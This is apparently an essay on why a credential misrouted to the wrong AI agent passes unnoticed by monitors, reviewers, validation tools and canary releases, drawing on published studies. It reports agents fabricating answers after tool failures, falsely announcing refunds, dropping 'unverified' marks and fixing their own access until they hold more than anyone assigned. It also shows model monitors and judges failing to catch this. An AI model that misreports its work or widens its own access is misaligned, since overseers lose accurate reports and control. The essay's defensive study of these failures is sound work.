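Suppose the company flags every new combination of agent and credential. If ten legitimate combinations appear each week and one misrouted combination appears each year, a reviewer would see 521 alerts a year. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 43 hours, which the company could probably spare. The greater danger is that a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless alerts might approve the bad one too.

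The wording of the alert could strongly affect whether the engineer notices the mistake. The engineer will confirm an alert that reads "The summarising agent now handles refund disputes", because that was the purpose of the edit, but will probably recognise the mistake if the alert reads "The summarising agent can now issue refunds".

Researchers have begun using language models to make inferred rules easier to read. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) presents a system that turns access logs into rules in ordinary language. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) tested Gemini and ChatGPT models on inferring rules based on attributes, such as a user's department, and found that scaling this to large systems remained an unsolved problem. Newer models may well manage it. But a log records only what the system allowed,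 so someone who knows what the summarising agent is for still has to review even a clear and accurate rule.

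## Why do monitors report that all is well?

A typical monitor tracks whether each agent responds, how many tasks end in an error, how long tasks take and what they cost. None of these measurements depends on which credential was sent with a task. After the engineer's edit at the imaginary company, every agent still responds and every task completes. The dashboard would probably look slightly better, because a cheaper agent now writes the dispute summaries.

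Ordinary software has long had faults that its monitors don't measure. Language models can also turn an error into text that looks like a normal result, which can mislead even a person who reads the output.

### Faults that no measurement covers

A gray failure is a fault that affects a system's users but that its monitor does not register. Huang and colleagues introduced the term in 2017 and, according to Wu, defined it by the difference between what an application experiences and what the observer records. For example, a server might answer the short test message its monitor sends every few seconds but lose one customer request in ten.

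Users affected by a gray failure can complain, but in the running example, whoever asked for the summary gets a good one. The stray credential is more like what *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) calls a silent semantic violation, in which a system violates a guarantee about its behaviour but keeps running and gives no error. Generic checks, such as watching for timeouts, can find a gray failure, but finding a silent violation requires knowing what the system is supposed to guarantee.

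Lou and colleagues sampled problem reports from nine widely used distributed systems, including databases and file systems. Silent violations made up 20% to 57% of the production failures in the sample, depending on the system, and 39% on average. They then studied 109 of the silent violations closely. Developers had given 45% of these one of the two highest priorities, compared with 23% of all the sampled failures.

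One case involved ZooKeeper, which keeps shared records for other programs. A program registered itself there and then crashed. ZooKeeper guarantees that it will delete such a record when the program's session ends, but it kept this one, and other programs kept trying to connect to the crashed program. A temporary permission that outlasts an emergency is a similar fault. In 17% of the cases, the system kept something in force that should have ended, and in 40% it met a guarantee at first and violated it later. A check that ran only once, at the start, would miss both kinds of failure.

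In 73% of these failures, the developers already had a test for the guarantee that was broken, but many of the tests used different timing, settings or requests from those in the failure. The imaginary company could easily make the same mistake by using the summarising agent's own read-only credential to test that the agent cannot issue a refund. That test would pass every day while the routing table sent the refund agent's credential with live tasks.

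In the 34 cases where users explained how they had noticed the problem, all of them had seen an indirect sign of it. About a third saw errors in other requests, and the rest saw something odd in logs, files or the performance of other tasks. One user found deletion markers in a database table from which nobody had deleted anything, and said they had been lucky to notice. The study includes only violations that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many never produced such a sign.

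### Systems that each work correctly

Every part of the imaginary company's system does its job after the edit. The orchestrator attaches the credential that the routing table lists, and the payment service accepts a valid credential. The mistake is in how these steps combine, so separate monitors on each part would detect nothing wrong.

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) examines failures of this kind, in which each system behaves as its own specification requires. It identifies 11 among 55 public reports of incidents at the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In one, a monitor that Google had taken out of service was no longer measuring a user-identification system's resource use but reported it as zero. The system that allocates capacity took zero to be the expected load and cut the allocation, which caused an outage that affected YouTube and Gmail.

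Most of these failures were easy to notice. The 11 cloud incidents lasted a median of 106 minutes and a maximum of 19 hours. The researchers also examined 120 cases from seven open-source systems, 89 of which (74%) involved a crash or something similar. The sample probably overrepresents crashes, since it contains only resolved reports that developers had rated as major or worse. Even so, it would be wrong to assume that faults between systems are usually silent.

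In 18 of the 30 cases that concerned configuration, one system silently ignored or overruled a setting that should have governed how it worked with another. For example, when the data-processing program Spark connected to the database software Hive, it ignored the settings for Kerberos, a system that programs use to prove their identity. An administrator who read the configuration file would have found the correct values. In another case, Spark reported success for jobs that had failed, so a monitor that relied on its reports would have counted those jobs as completed.

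### What an agent does with a refusal

A misrouting fault that removes a permission should be easy to notice, but only if the agent reports the refusal. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks and made their tools fail in nine ways, for a total of 2,100 runs.

| Fault in the tool | Honest failure | False answer stated as fact | Correct answer |
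|---|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 78.1% | 15.3% | 6.6% |
| Login required | 53.4% | 13.2% | 33.3% |
| Malformed output | 28.1% | 16.4% | 55.6% |
| Timeout | 25.3% | 14.7% | 60.0% |
| Partial data | 22.2% | 38.3% | 39.5% |
| All nine faults | 37.1% | 17.3% | 45.6% |

The agents usually admitted that they had failed after an outright refusal, which is evidence against the idea that agents routinely hide wrongful refusals. But the researchers had prevented the agents from fixing the access problem themselves. When they lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after a refusal rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while a small Llama model's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. When an agent fixes its own access, the user gets the answer, but the company loses the failed task that would have revealed the wrong permission. The agent may also end up with more access than anyone assigned to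 it. If fixing access depends on ability, as the gap between the two models suggests, better agents will leave fewer failed tasks for a monitor to count.

Partial data was the most deceptive fault. In one task, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. Agents seldom questioned such data. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once. Two of the four agents were Llama 3.1 models, which are well behind current ones. But even DeepSeek-V4, which gave the fewest false answers, answered falsely in 27.2% of its partial-data runs.

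The result matters for permissions because services don't always refuse a request outright. Many databases can leave out the records a caller isn't allowed to see and return the rest without an error. If the engineer had given the refund agent a credential that covered only some regions, the agent might have added up half of a customer's orders and reported the total without a caveat, and the monitor would have recorded a completed task.

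The status a service gives its response can greatly affect whether a model reports a failure honestly. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, by asking it for values such as an account balance when the tool returned nothing usable. None of the answers was dishonest when the response had the status "error", but 45.3% were when the tool withheld the value for permission reasons and gave the status "ok". The study counts an answer as dishonest even if it only repeats the redaction mark as though it were the value. Most readers would spot that, so the share of failures that stay hidden in practice would be lower.

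None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues audited told the model what to do when a tool fails. Requiring the model to begin its answer by stating whether the retrieval had succeeded reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% across all the failure types. Monitoring software could also read that statement without interpreting the rest of the answer.

A service can also run a different query from the one the agent sent. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four versions of a query to one service, and all four responses carried the code for success. The service returned 28,417 results when they wrote the job level as "vp", but none when they wrote "vice_president". When they wrote the range of company sizes with a hyphen instead of a comma, it returned 160,884 results. It returned the same number when they left the range out, so it had apparently dropped that filter.

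### The platform crisis that never happened

A system can turn an error message into a false report. Wu's assistant ran a nightly job to find themes across about 290 notes. A first set of model calls extracted signals from the notes, and a final call combined those signals into an analysis for the user.

One night, a malformed character in text from the web interrupted the program while it was writing a request to a model. The request went out incomplete, and the software that passes requests to the models could not read it and returned an error. The program's logging function wrote the error to the same output that the next step collected as results, so the error messages went into the store of signals.

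The final model call was supposed to find connections between fields, but it received error messages instead of themes. It produced a confident analysis of an invented "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models), and the assistant sent this to its user as a routine digest. Every test passed, and a monitor that counted digests would have recorded a success. Wu added several safeguards. The most important was a change of a few characters that sent log messages to a separate channel.

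In another incident, the software stored a system alert in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model said it was following up on the alert and told the user to give a scheduling program access to the whole disk. If the user had agreed, the misplaced alert would have given the program access that nobody had a reason to grant.

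Even when an error reaches a person, the message may omit the cause. An evening digest failed two days in a row because a free allowance with a model provider had run out, but the error message was "502: Bad Gateway", which suggests a network problem. The provider's response included the reason, but three programs passed the error along and each discarded part of it. The reason for a refused permission could be lost in the same way, and an engineer would then check the network instead of the routing table.

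### Sixty days of empty output

The longest failure in Wu's study began when backups to an external drive failed because macOS, by default, does not give jobs started by its scheduler access to the whole disk. People normally complain when they are refused access, but nobody notices a missing backup until they need it.

Over several weeks, the investigation ruled out six explanations, including file ownership, locks and a loose connection. macOS was also refusing access to the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and the diagnostic program recorded the empty output as normal. The operating system's own log eventually showed the refusals. Wu then changed the tools to record error messages separately and to label refusals correctly.

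Wu counts all 60 days as silence, although people were investigating the failure for several weeks of that time. Detection therefore took less than 60 days, and diagnosis took the rest. The misleading tools prolonged the diagnosis, and would presumably have delayed detection too if anyone had relied on them to find the fault.

The summary of one of Wu's audits had a related flaw. It counted only failed checks, so it left out a check that had crashed and reported that all the rules held. The imaginary company could be misled in the same way if it ran its monitor under an account that couldn't read the payment service's log. The monitor would find no unauthorised refunds, even if there had been some. To avoid misleading the company, it would have to report how many log entries it had read as well as how many problems it had found.

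### How "unverified" disappears

Agents often shorten the information they pass to one another, which can remove the words that mark a claim as doubtful. For example, a note on the routing change might read "the summarising agent may need the refund credential (unverified)". If an agent condenses this to "the summarising agent needs the refund credential", the next agent has no reason to question it.

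Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how often models drop such a mark from claims that an action is authorised. Summarising models dropped it in 10% to 13% of outputs, and models that condensed notes for an agent's memory dropped it in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. Once the mark was gone, models acting as monitors tended to approve more of the risky actions. The models that condensed notes were small (at most 14 billion parameters), and current large models may well keep the mark more often.

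Other agents can then reinforce the claim by repeating it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, ran experiments on six agent frameworks and found that small errors could become a false consensus as agents reused each other's output. In their model, an agent picks up a false claim with probability *β* per round from each agent it reads that holds the claim, and later drops it with probability *δ* per round. The best fit for a decentralised group was *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025. An agent that reads two others holding the claim would therefore have a 1 − (1 − 0.37)², or about 60%, chance of picking it up each round, but only a 2.5% chance per round of dropping it afterwards. A company that treated agreement among its agents as confirmation could count one guess several times.

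Hu recommends keeping the verification status in a separate field attached to the claim, so that it isn't lost when the claim is summarized. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a similar approach and found that agents preserved claims more accurately when each claim included its source and a record of what supported it. For the routing change, the field could name the person who approved the credential, or be empty if nobody had.

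### Reviewers that check the wrong thing

Many multi-agent systems include an agent that reviews the others' work. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works when agents write and repair code. The researchers gave 150 programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable records of the agents' work. Automated security checks flagged 252 cases in which the code passed its functional tests but looked unsafe. The researchers read these cases and confirmed 170 as silent failures.

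In 48.2% of the confirmed cases, the agents left out a necessary protection. In 30.6% they introduced a new vulnerability, and in 21.2% they added a protection that didn't work properly. The four multi-agent frameworks accounted for 115 of the failures. In 87 of these, the flaw followed one of three patterns in which a reviewer was present but did not stop it. In one task, the planning agent left out the requirement to limit which files a user could request. The engineering agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that it did everything in the plan.

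These failures involve insecure code rather than permissions. In the ten cases closest to a permission fault, an agent wrote a secret, such as a password or signing key, directly into the code. The sample also includes only flaws that survived to the end, so we can't tell from it how many the reviewers caught, and GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models. But the reviewer's mistake could easily recur with misrouting. A reviewer that checks whether a dispute summary is accurate and complete will approve it, because nothing is wrong with the summary itself.

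### What a model can find in the records

Agents leave more readable records than most software. A transcript can show the task, every tool call and its result, and often the reasoning in between, mostly in ordinary language. Bai and colleagues used such records to trace each flaw to the agent whose work first showed it, and Anthropic's monitors found misconfigured sandboxes by reading transcripts. If the company's transcripts included credentials, a model could detect that an agent writing a summary had permission to issue refunds.

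Wu's daily reviewer, the language model that criticised the assistant's output, caught real faults, including an invented claim. But it also looked for a file in the wrong place, the same type of error that had left another component unfiltered for five days. It worked from a sample of the text, and once wrongly reported that a message had been cut short. Wu concludes that such a reviewer needs the same checks as the system it reviews.

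Models are also poor at recognising when an agent has falsely claimed success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In some, an agent announced a refund that the database did not contain. A misrouted refund request could end the same way if it reached an agent with no refund tool. False claims of success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks. They made up only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

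Advani then asked five models to judge whether the agents had succeeded. The usual measure for such a test is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. No model scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because a confident closing message tended to sway their ratings. A much simpler program that used word statistics scored 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may do better, but they would still need evidence other than the agent's own account.

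A model with independent evidence can do considerably better. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that combined a stronger model with code that compared each answer with what the tools had returned. It reduced false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. An early version, which only asked the model whether an answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. The improved monitor helped little with partial data, where false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because it intervened only after a visible error and partial data doesn't produce one.

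*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that a model judge given the results of a consistency check flagged 82.4% of runs with a faulty tool response and 13.9% of runs without one. The flag alone achieved little, because the agent still reported the suspect figure in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

As an illustration, suppose a judge achieved the same rates on the imaginary company's tasks. Each day it would flag about 82 of the 100 misrouted tasks, but also about 1,376 of the other 9,900. Only one alert in 18 would be real, and nobody would have time to read them all.

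Grouping the alerts by route would make the fault much easier to find. On a normal route with 100 tasks a day, the judge would flag about 14 tasks, while on the refund-dispute route it would flag about 82. An engineer could see that difference on the first day without reading any transcripts. This works only if the judge can see something that distinguishes the misrouted tasks from the rest. If the transcripts left out the credential, the judge would probably flag the refund-dispute route about as often as any other.

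## Can validation before release catch the fault?

Configuration validation means checking settings, or the effects of changing them, before the settings go live. If it caught the engineer's edit to the routing table, no task would carry the stray credential. Most validation tools examine only the settings, and they would accept the edit. The methods most likely to catch it compute what each agent could do before and after the change and list the differences. They would have to cover the orchestrator as well as the payment service, and someone would have to read the list.

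The studies in this section tested their methods on ordinary software, so we infer from how each method works whether it would catch the stray credential.

### Checking the form of a setting

The simplest checks test whether a setting follows rules about its form. A program might confirm that every row in the routing table names an existing agent and credential. The engineer's row passes because both exist.

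Checks like these would still catch some privilege faults. For example, a check that rejected unknown fields would catch a misspelled tool-restriction field in a Claude Code subagent before release.

It isn't clear how many serious mistakes are this simple. Obvious errors such as typos were common in the Facebook study. But Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, write that trivial mistakes rarely caused the hundreds of failures they analysed, which they attribute to companies reviewing and validating changes. They also count failures in which a valid setting exposes a bug, and this may explain part of the difference between the two studies. A company that already reviews its changes carefully probably has less to gain from format checks.

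### Inferring rules from the source code

A program's code contains many rules about its settings that nobody has written down elsewhere. *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes SPEX, a tool that extracts these rules. A developer adds a few lines to show where the program stores its settings, and SPEX then follows each value through the code. If the program passes a value to a function that opens files, the setting must be a file path. If the program rejects or resets values outside certain limits, those limits are the permitted range. SPEX also infers rules about pairs of settings. In MySQL, for example, the maximum word length for a text search must be greater than the minimum.

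SPEX inferred about 3,800 constraints on more than 2,500 settings in a commercial storage system and six open-source server programs. The researchers then deliberately broke the constraints and counted a weakness whenever a program failed to identify the wrong setting. They found 743 weaknesses, and in 599 of them (81%) the program silently changed or ignored the value. Squid, for instance, treated an on/off setting as "off" unless the value was exactly "on", so an administrator who wrote "yes" or "enable" turned the feature off. Squid's developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. If an agent platform read `restrict_tools: yes` the way Squid did, the agent would keep all its tools.

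Xu and colleagues reviewed past misconfigurations in four of the systems and found that SPEX could have helped avoid 24.5% to 38.0% of them, depending on the system. In another 18.0% to 38.3%, the setting met every constraint but didn't do what the user wanted. Their example is a valid permission setting that gives a user too little access. The stray credential is also a valid setting, but it gives an agent too much access.

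SPEX would miss the fault because it infers rules from code, and the orchestrator's code contains no rule about which credential belongs with which agent. The code attaches whatever credential the row names.

### Settings that cancel each other

Settings that are each valid can also cause a fault together. In *Static Detection of Silent Misconfigurations with Deep Interaction Analysis*, Zhang, Piskac and colleagues (2021) studied cases in which a user changes a setting and nothing happens, often because another setting overrides it. One user of the Apache web server wanted to admit visitors from a single country but block some proxy servers there. One line of the configuration allowed the country and another denied the proxies. A third line, `order deny,allow`, made Apache apply the denial before the permission, so the permission overrode the denial and the proxies got in.

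The team's tool, ConfigX, works out from the source code which settings can override which, and looks for those combinations in configuration files. It found more than 2,200 silent misconfigurations in 457 files in less than an hour. The researchers also read 27 forum cases about Apache. In 20 of them the cause was an interaction between settings, and in 19 Apache had given no message. The researchers had searched for cases of this kind, so these proportions don't apply to misconfiguration in general.

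ConfigX looks for settings that have no effect. A similar tool for agents could warn a developer, for example, that some permission modes of the main conversation override a Claude Code subagent's own mode. But it would pass the engineer's row, because both columns work exactly as written.

### Rehearsing the later use of a setting

PCheck, the tool released with the 2016 study of latent errors, tests a setting before the program needs it. It finds the instructions that will use the setting, copies them into a small checking program and runs the copy when the server starts. It replaces instructions that would change anything. For example, where the server would open a file, the copy only checks that the file exists and that the server has permission to open it. If the copy produces an exception or an error code, PCheck reports the setting.

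Xu and colleagues tried PCheck on 58 real latent errors, and it caught 44 (76%).

| Type of latent error | Caught by PCheck |
|---|---|
| Wrong type or format | 14 of 14 |
| Undefined option or value out of range | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong file or directory | 14 of 19 |
| Other | 10 of 19 |

PCheck's design drew on 37 of these errors. The other 21 came from earlier studies of real failures and make a fairer test, and PCheck caught 15 of them (71%). It also found 282 errors in 830 configuration files from mailing lists and forums, with three false alarms. The checks took less than a second in most of the programs.

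PCheck could report that a fallback route depended on a missing credential file months before anyone used the route. But it would pass a stray credential that granted too much access, because rehearsing the use of that credential would produce no error. Like users' complaints, a rehearsal can expose missing permissions but not excessive ones. PCheck doesn't even create a check for a setting whose use can't produce an error.

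### Running tests with production settings

Developers usually run tests with settings chosen for the test, which may differ from those a company uses. Sun and colleagues changed existing tests to read production settings instead. Some tests assume one particular value and fail with any other, even a valid one. Their software tried several valid values for each setting and excluded the setting from any test that failed for this reason. This gave them 7,974 tests for five open-source systems, including HDFS and HBase.

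The tests detected 62 of 64 real failures caused by configuration changes, although detecting 11 of those required small manual edits to the tests. PCheck could have detected at most 41. In 13 of the 64 failures, the new setting was valid but exposed a bug. For example, turning on Hadoop's authorisation check caused a later refresh operation to fail.

In 58 of the 62 detections, the program raised an exception. One test timed out, and only three failed because the system's behaviour didn't match what the test required. The stray credential causes no exception or delay, so to catch it, a test would have to specify what the summarising agent must not be able to do.

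The 64 failures were also noticeable enough for users to report. When the researchers planted 1,055 wrong values, the tests missed 300 (28%). In 184 of these misses, no test exposed the effect of the wrong value. In 42, the tests could not detect that the result was wrong. The remaining 74 had no observable effect because the program corrected the value or masked its effects.

This method could catch the engineer's mistake. Suppose the company has a test that sends a refund dispute through the orchestrator, then checks that a copy of the payment service refuses a refund requested with the credential that arrives with the dispute. The test would fail before release if it used the engineer's edited routing table, but it would pass every time if it used a made-up one.

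But someone has to think of that test first. The company would need similar tests for every other action each agent should not be able to take, and a person would have to specify the right answer for each.

### The same requests before and after a change

An ACtest sends the same requests to a copy of a system with the old settings and with the new ones, and lists every request whose decision changes, so nobody has to specify the right answers. Xiang and colleagues used ACtests to find the exposed files in the Docker images. They argue that other configuration tests are unsuitable for access control because those tests check for crashes, exceptions or slow performance, and a wrong access rule causes no clear symptom of failure.

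Each request has a subject, an object and an action. For example, a visitor (the subject) might ask to read (the action) a file (the object). The ACtest reports every request for which the old and new settings produce different decisions.

The copy runs the real program on the real data because the settings alone may not show whether a rule is dangerous. For example, leaving a directory off a blocklist matters only if the directory contains something sensitive. The copy reads production files directly but writes to a separate layer that the live system never uses. Its database works the same way, and a virtual network prevents the copy from contacting live services.

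Carrying out every request in full would take too long. Programs usually decide whether to allow a request before they do most of the work, so the researchers removed the work that came after that decision. In Wikipedia's software, their first version also removed the access checks, and ACtest found none of the changes. An improved version compares requests that the program allows with requests it refuses, locates the last access check and skips only what follows. This reduced testing time by 9% to 99%. Testing took less than ten minutes for four of the five systems and 1.2 hours for a part of Wikipedia.

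In the Docker experiment, each application's official image was the "before" and a third party's modified version was the "after". Across the 193 modified images, ACtests found 874 changes that allowed something the official image refused, including the 168 vulnerabilities. The researchers reported 135 of the vulnerabilities to the images' maintainers, who confirmed 54 and rejected eight. Some of the rejected reports described real exposures that the maintainers considered harmless, for example because the image ran only on an internal network. The paper doesn't report an outcome for the other 73.

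The most common type of vulnerability, with 46 cases, was an exposed internal interface, usually one that an administrator had unknowingly added by installing an extension. One image of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, gained a test file that could let anyone run code on the server, even though nobody had edited an access rule. The same could happen in an agent deployment if someone connected an MCP server for reading disputes and it also supplied a tool for issuing refunds.

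Xiang and colleagues then made random changes to access permissions in copies of five working systems. They generated the test requests by replaying old requests from access logs and by synthesising every combination of subject, object and action.

| System | Planted changes | Found by replaying logs | Found with synthesised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 930 | 739 (80%) | 930 (100%) |
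| Company's web proxy | 4,861 | 0 (0%) | 4,861 (100%) |
| University course website | 303 | 242 (80%) | 303 (100%) |
| Research centre's website | 710 | 106 (15%) | 710 (100%) |
| Research group's website | 178 | 19 (11%) | 178 (100%) |

Replaying logs worked fairly well when people had already requested most of the pages. Wikipedia's logs covered 18 years, while the company's covered only 1.4 days and exposed none of the planted changes. Synthesised requests exposed every planted change, but only because the researchers could list all the subjects, objects and actions. An administrator who left a tool off the list would get no warning about it.

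### The engineer's edit in an ACtest

Like P-DIFF, an ACtest of the payment service alone would miss the stray credential, because the service receives the same credential before and after the edit.

The copy would have to include the orchestrator, and the test would have to treat the agent as the subject. The sample tasks would have to include a refund dispute, because the summarising agent gets the refund agent's credential only with those disputes. For each sample task, the ACtest could then try every tool with the credential the orchestrator attached.

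With synthesised requests, the report would have at least two entries. The summarising agent can now read refund disputes, as the engineer wanted, but it can also issue refunds. A person would probably see immediately that the permission to issue refunds was a mistake.

Replaying logged requests would probably show only that the agent reading the disputes had changed. The summarising agent has never tried to issue a refund, so the log contains no such attempt to replay.

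Some large companies nevertheless use replay. Uber built a simulator after an accidental change to an access policy left customers of its food-delivery service unable to modify orders. The simulator runs requests from the past 30 or 90 days, depending on the type of policy, against both the current policy and the proposed one. The person proposing the change can get a report in about 30 seconds.

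About 10% of the policy changes that people make by hand at Uber remove access. According to Uber, many of the rest could grant more access than intended. The simulation starts automatically only when a change removes access, but a reviewer can start one for other pending changes. The automatic trigger makes sense for preventing outages, but it covers mistakes that users would report anyway.

Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a similar tool, whose stated purpose is to ensure that nobody loses access they need. It replays requests from the past 90 days and fails if there are more than 5,000. If each of the imaginary company's tasks produced one logged request, half a day's work would reach that limit. One account can give another a temporary token with part of its own access, much as an orchestrator hands a credential to an agent. If an administrator changes the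 first account's permissions, the simulator also doesn't calculate the effect on the second.

### Comparing two policies by logic

Cloud providers can also compare access policies without sending any requests. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, a tool that turns each policy into a logical formula that is true for every request the policy allows and false for the rest.

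Their example concerns a university course. Under policy X, students may read the exam, and teaching assistants may read the exam and the answers. Under policy Y, everyone may read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. For requests to read a file, the formulas are:

X = (student ∧ exam) ∨ (assistant ∧ (exam ∨ answers))

Y = (file in course folder) ∧ ¬(student ∧ answers)

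Suppose an administrator replaces X with Y. A solver checks whether anyone loses access by looking for a request that makes X ∧ ¬Y true. There is none, so nobody would have reason to complain. The solver then checks whether anyone gains access by looking for a request that makes Y ∧ ¬X true, and there are many. For example, a stranger could read the class list or even the answers.

Because the solver works with formulas, it covers every possible request, including ones nobody has ever made. It can also handle policies with wildcards, such as "any file whose name begins with Exam", where listing every request would be impractical. Zelkova answered 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds, and AWS services used it many millions of times a day.

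AWS offers a check for whether an updated policy allows anything the existing one did not. In an example from AWS, the check runs whenever a developer proposes a change to the main copy of the code, so a policy that grants too much can fail the check before release. Writing about its policy language Cedar, AWS argues that testing sample questions, such as whether Alice can view a certain document, catches only obvious problems.

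Delegation makes the comparison harder. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues show in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (2025) that checking policies one at a time can give the wrong answer. In their example, a role called Ace tries to read photos that belong to another account. The photo store's policy grants access to Ace's account but doesn't mention Ace. If Ace's own policy also permits the access, AWS allows the request, because Ace's account has delegated its access to Ace.

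A tool that checked the two policies separately would find that Ace's own policy allows the request and that the photo store's policy doesn't allow it, because it doesn't name Ace. The tool would get the same results if the photo store had no policy, even though AWS would refuse the request only in that case, so combining the separate results can't distinguish the two cases. Barnett and colleagues therefore built a model that checks the account as well as the role and follows the delegation from one to the other. It also handles longer chains of delegation, and several AWS applications now use it.

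Even this model would not catch the stray credential if it had only the AWS policies, because the engineer's edit doesn't change the policy attached to the refund agent's credential. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* explains that its custom checks use only the information in the policies they receive. The company's routing table isn't one of those policies.

Someone would have to translate the table into the same logical form. The edited row would become a statement that if the task is a refund dispute, the agent is the summarising agent and the credential is the refund agent's. This shouldn't be difficult for a table with a few dozen rows. The solver could then find a request that only the new table allows, in which the summarising agent issues a refund.

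### A million combinations

The imaginary company has 96,000 combinations of agent, tool and resource to check. If permission also depends on which of the other 11 agents delegated the task, there are 1,056,000 combinations (96,000 × 11).

A computer can test that many combinations. At 1,000 requests a second, testing all 96,000 before and after a change would take just over three minutes, and testing all 1,056,000 would take 35 minutes. No language model has to run, because each test checks only whether a request is allowed or refused. Recording a second delegating agent would multiply the larger number by ten and increase the time to nearly six hours, which is too slow for every edit but manageable overnight. A logical comparison could avoid listing the combinations at all.

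People can't review the results one by one. If a change altered 1% of the decisions, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each altered decision would need about two hours and 40 minutes for the smaller set and more than 29 hours for the larger one.

Grouping helps a lot. ACtests combine requests that share a feature, such as all the files in one directory, and flag the most suspicious. In the Docker experiment, the 874 changes came to between four and five per image, few enough for anyone to read. But grouping can hide the entry that matters. If a report combined every change under "refund disputes", the engineer might see "The summarising agent has new access to refund disputes" and approve it. The report would have to list permission to read disputes separately from permission to pay refunds.

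Automatic flags may not solve this. The flags in ACtests depend on known danger signs, such as file names that begin with a dot, and they left the other 706 of the 874 changes for someone to examine. The company would need its own danger signs, such as any tool that pays out money or deletes records.

### When a model chooses the route

Before-and-after comparisons work best when the same request always gets the same decision. If a language model routes tasks by reading descriptions of the agents, it might send a dispute to the refund agent in one test and the same dispute to the summarising agent in the next. Suppose it chooses the wrong agent for one dispute in 1,000. A test with 100 disputes would have about a 90% chance of missing the mistake. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the company would need to test about 3,000 disputes, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model or any of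 the descriptions.

Descriptions are hard to validate because they are written in plain language, which has no schema. An engineer could move refund disputes to the summarising agent by adding "handles refund disputes" to its description, without touching a routing table. Format checkers, SPEX and PCheck cannot check a sentence like that. A language model could review the edit, and it would probably notice a refund credential attached to an agent described as a summariser. But it would be relying on the description, which might be out of date or too vague.

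The company could limit the harm from a wrong route by tying credentials to agents instead of tasks. If the summarising agent could use only its own read-only credential, a wrong route could give it the wrong work but not the power to issue refunds. Validation would then have to cover the fixed permissions of 12 agents, whatever the router did.

### Deciding what was intended

ACtests and logical comparison find changes in access, but cannot determine which changes the company wanted. They also miss a fault that was there from the start if the company only compares each version with the previous one. The Docker experiment instead compared each image with an official version, so it could find mistakes no matter how old they were.

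A company has no official version of its own agents' permissions, but it could write an upper limit for each agent. Backes and colleagues let users write such limits in the same language as the policies. The limit for the summarising agent might allow it only to read disputes and write summaries. The solver would look for any request that the current settings allow and the limit forbids. It would find the stray credential whenever the company ran the check, whether on the day of the engineer's edit or years later.

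Twelve such limits would take little time to write, though someone would have to update them as the agents' jobs changed. They should be stored separately from the routing table, and a different person should approve changes to them. Otherwise an engineer whose edit failed the check could raise the limit until the edit passed, much as administrators widen permissions until an error goes away.

Even good limits protect only against changes that go through the check. An engineer who edits live settings during an outage may skip it, and so may an outside operator who adds a tool to their MCP server. Running the same comparison every night would catch these changes if they lasted, but only after they had taken effect.

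## Can canary releases catch it?

A canary release would probably not catch the engineer's edit to the routing table. In a canary release, a company tries a change on a small share of its live traffic and compares the results with the rest before rolling it out to everyone. The comparison usually covers things such as errors, crashes and speed, and a credential can go to the wrong agent without affecting any of them. Negative probes and planted credentials test for excess permissions directly, but they cover only the routes and credentials that somebody thought to include.

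### How Facebook tried out new settings

By 2015, Facebook's engineers were changing settings thousands of times a day, and a change could reach hundreds of thousands of servers in about 15 seconds. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes four safeguards. A program checked each new setting against rules, and another engineer reviewed it. Changes to user-facing products also went through automated tests in a sandbox. Finally, a canary service tried the setting on servers handling real users' requests.

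The canary service followed a canary spec, which divided the trial into phases. The first phase might use 20 servers and the second a full cluster of thousands. For each phase, the spec listed the target servers, the health measures to collect and the conditions for passing. For example, the click-through rate on servers with the new setting might have to be no more than a certain percentage below the rate on servers with the old one. The trial took about ten minutes, and the service restored the old setting if it found a problem.

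Configuration changes accounted for 16% of high-impact incidents at Facebook over three months, according to a summary of the paper in Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*. *Configuration Testing* (Xu and Legunsen, 2019) reports that 42% of these configuration incidents came from obvious mistakes and 22% from valid changes that exposed a bug in the code. That leaves about 36% for subtler mistakes, such as settings that cause trouble only under heavy load.

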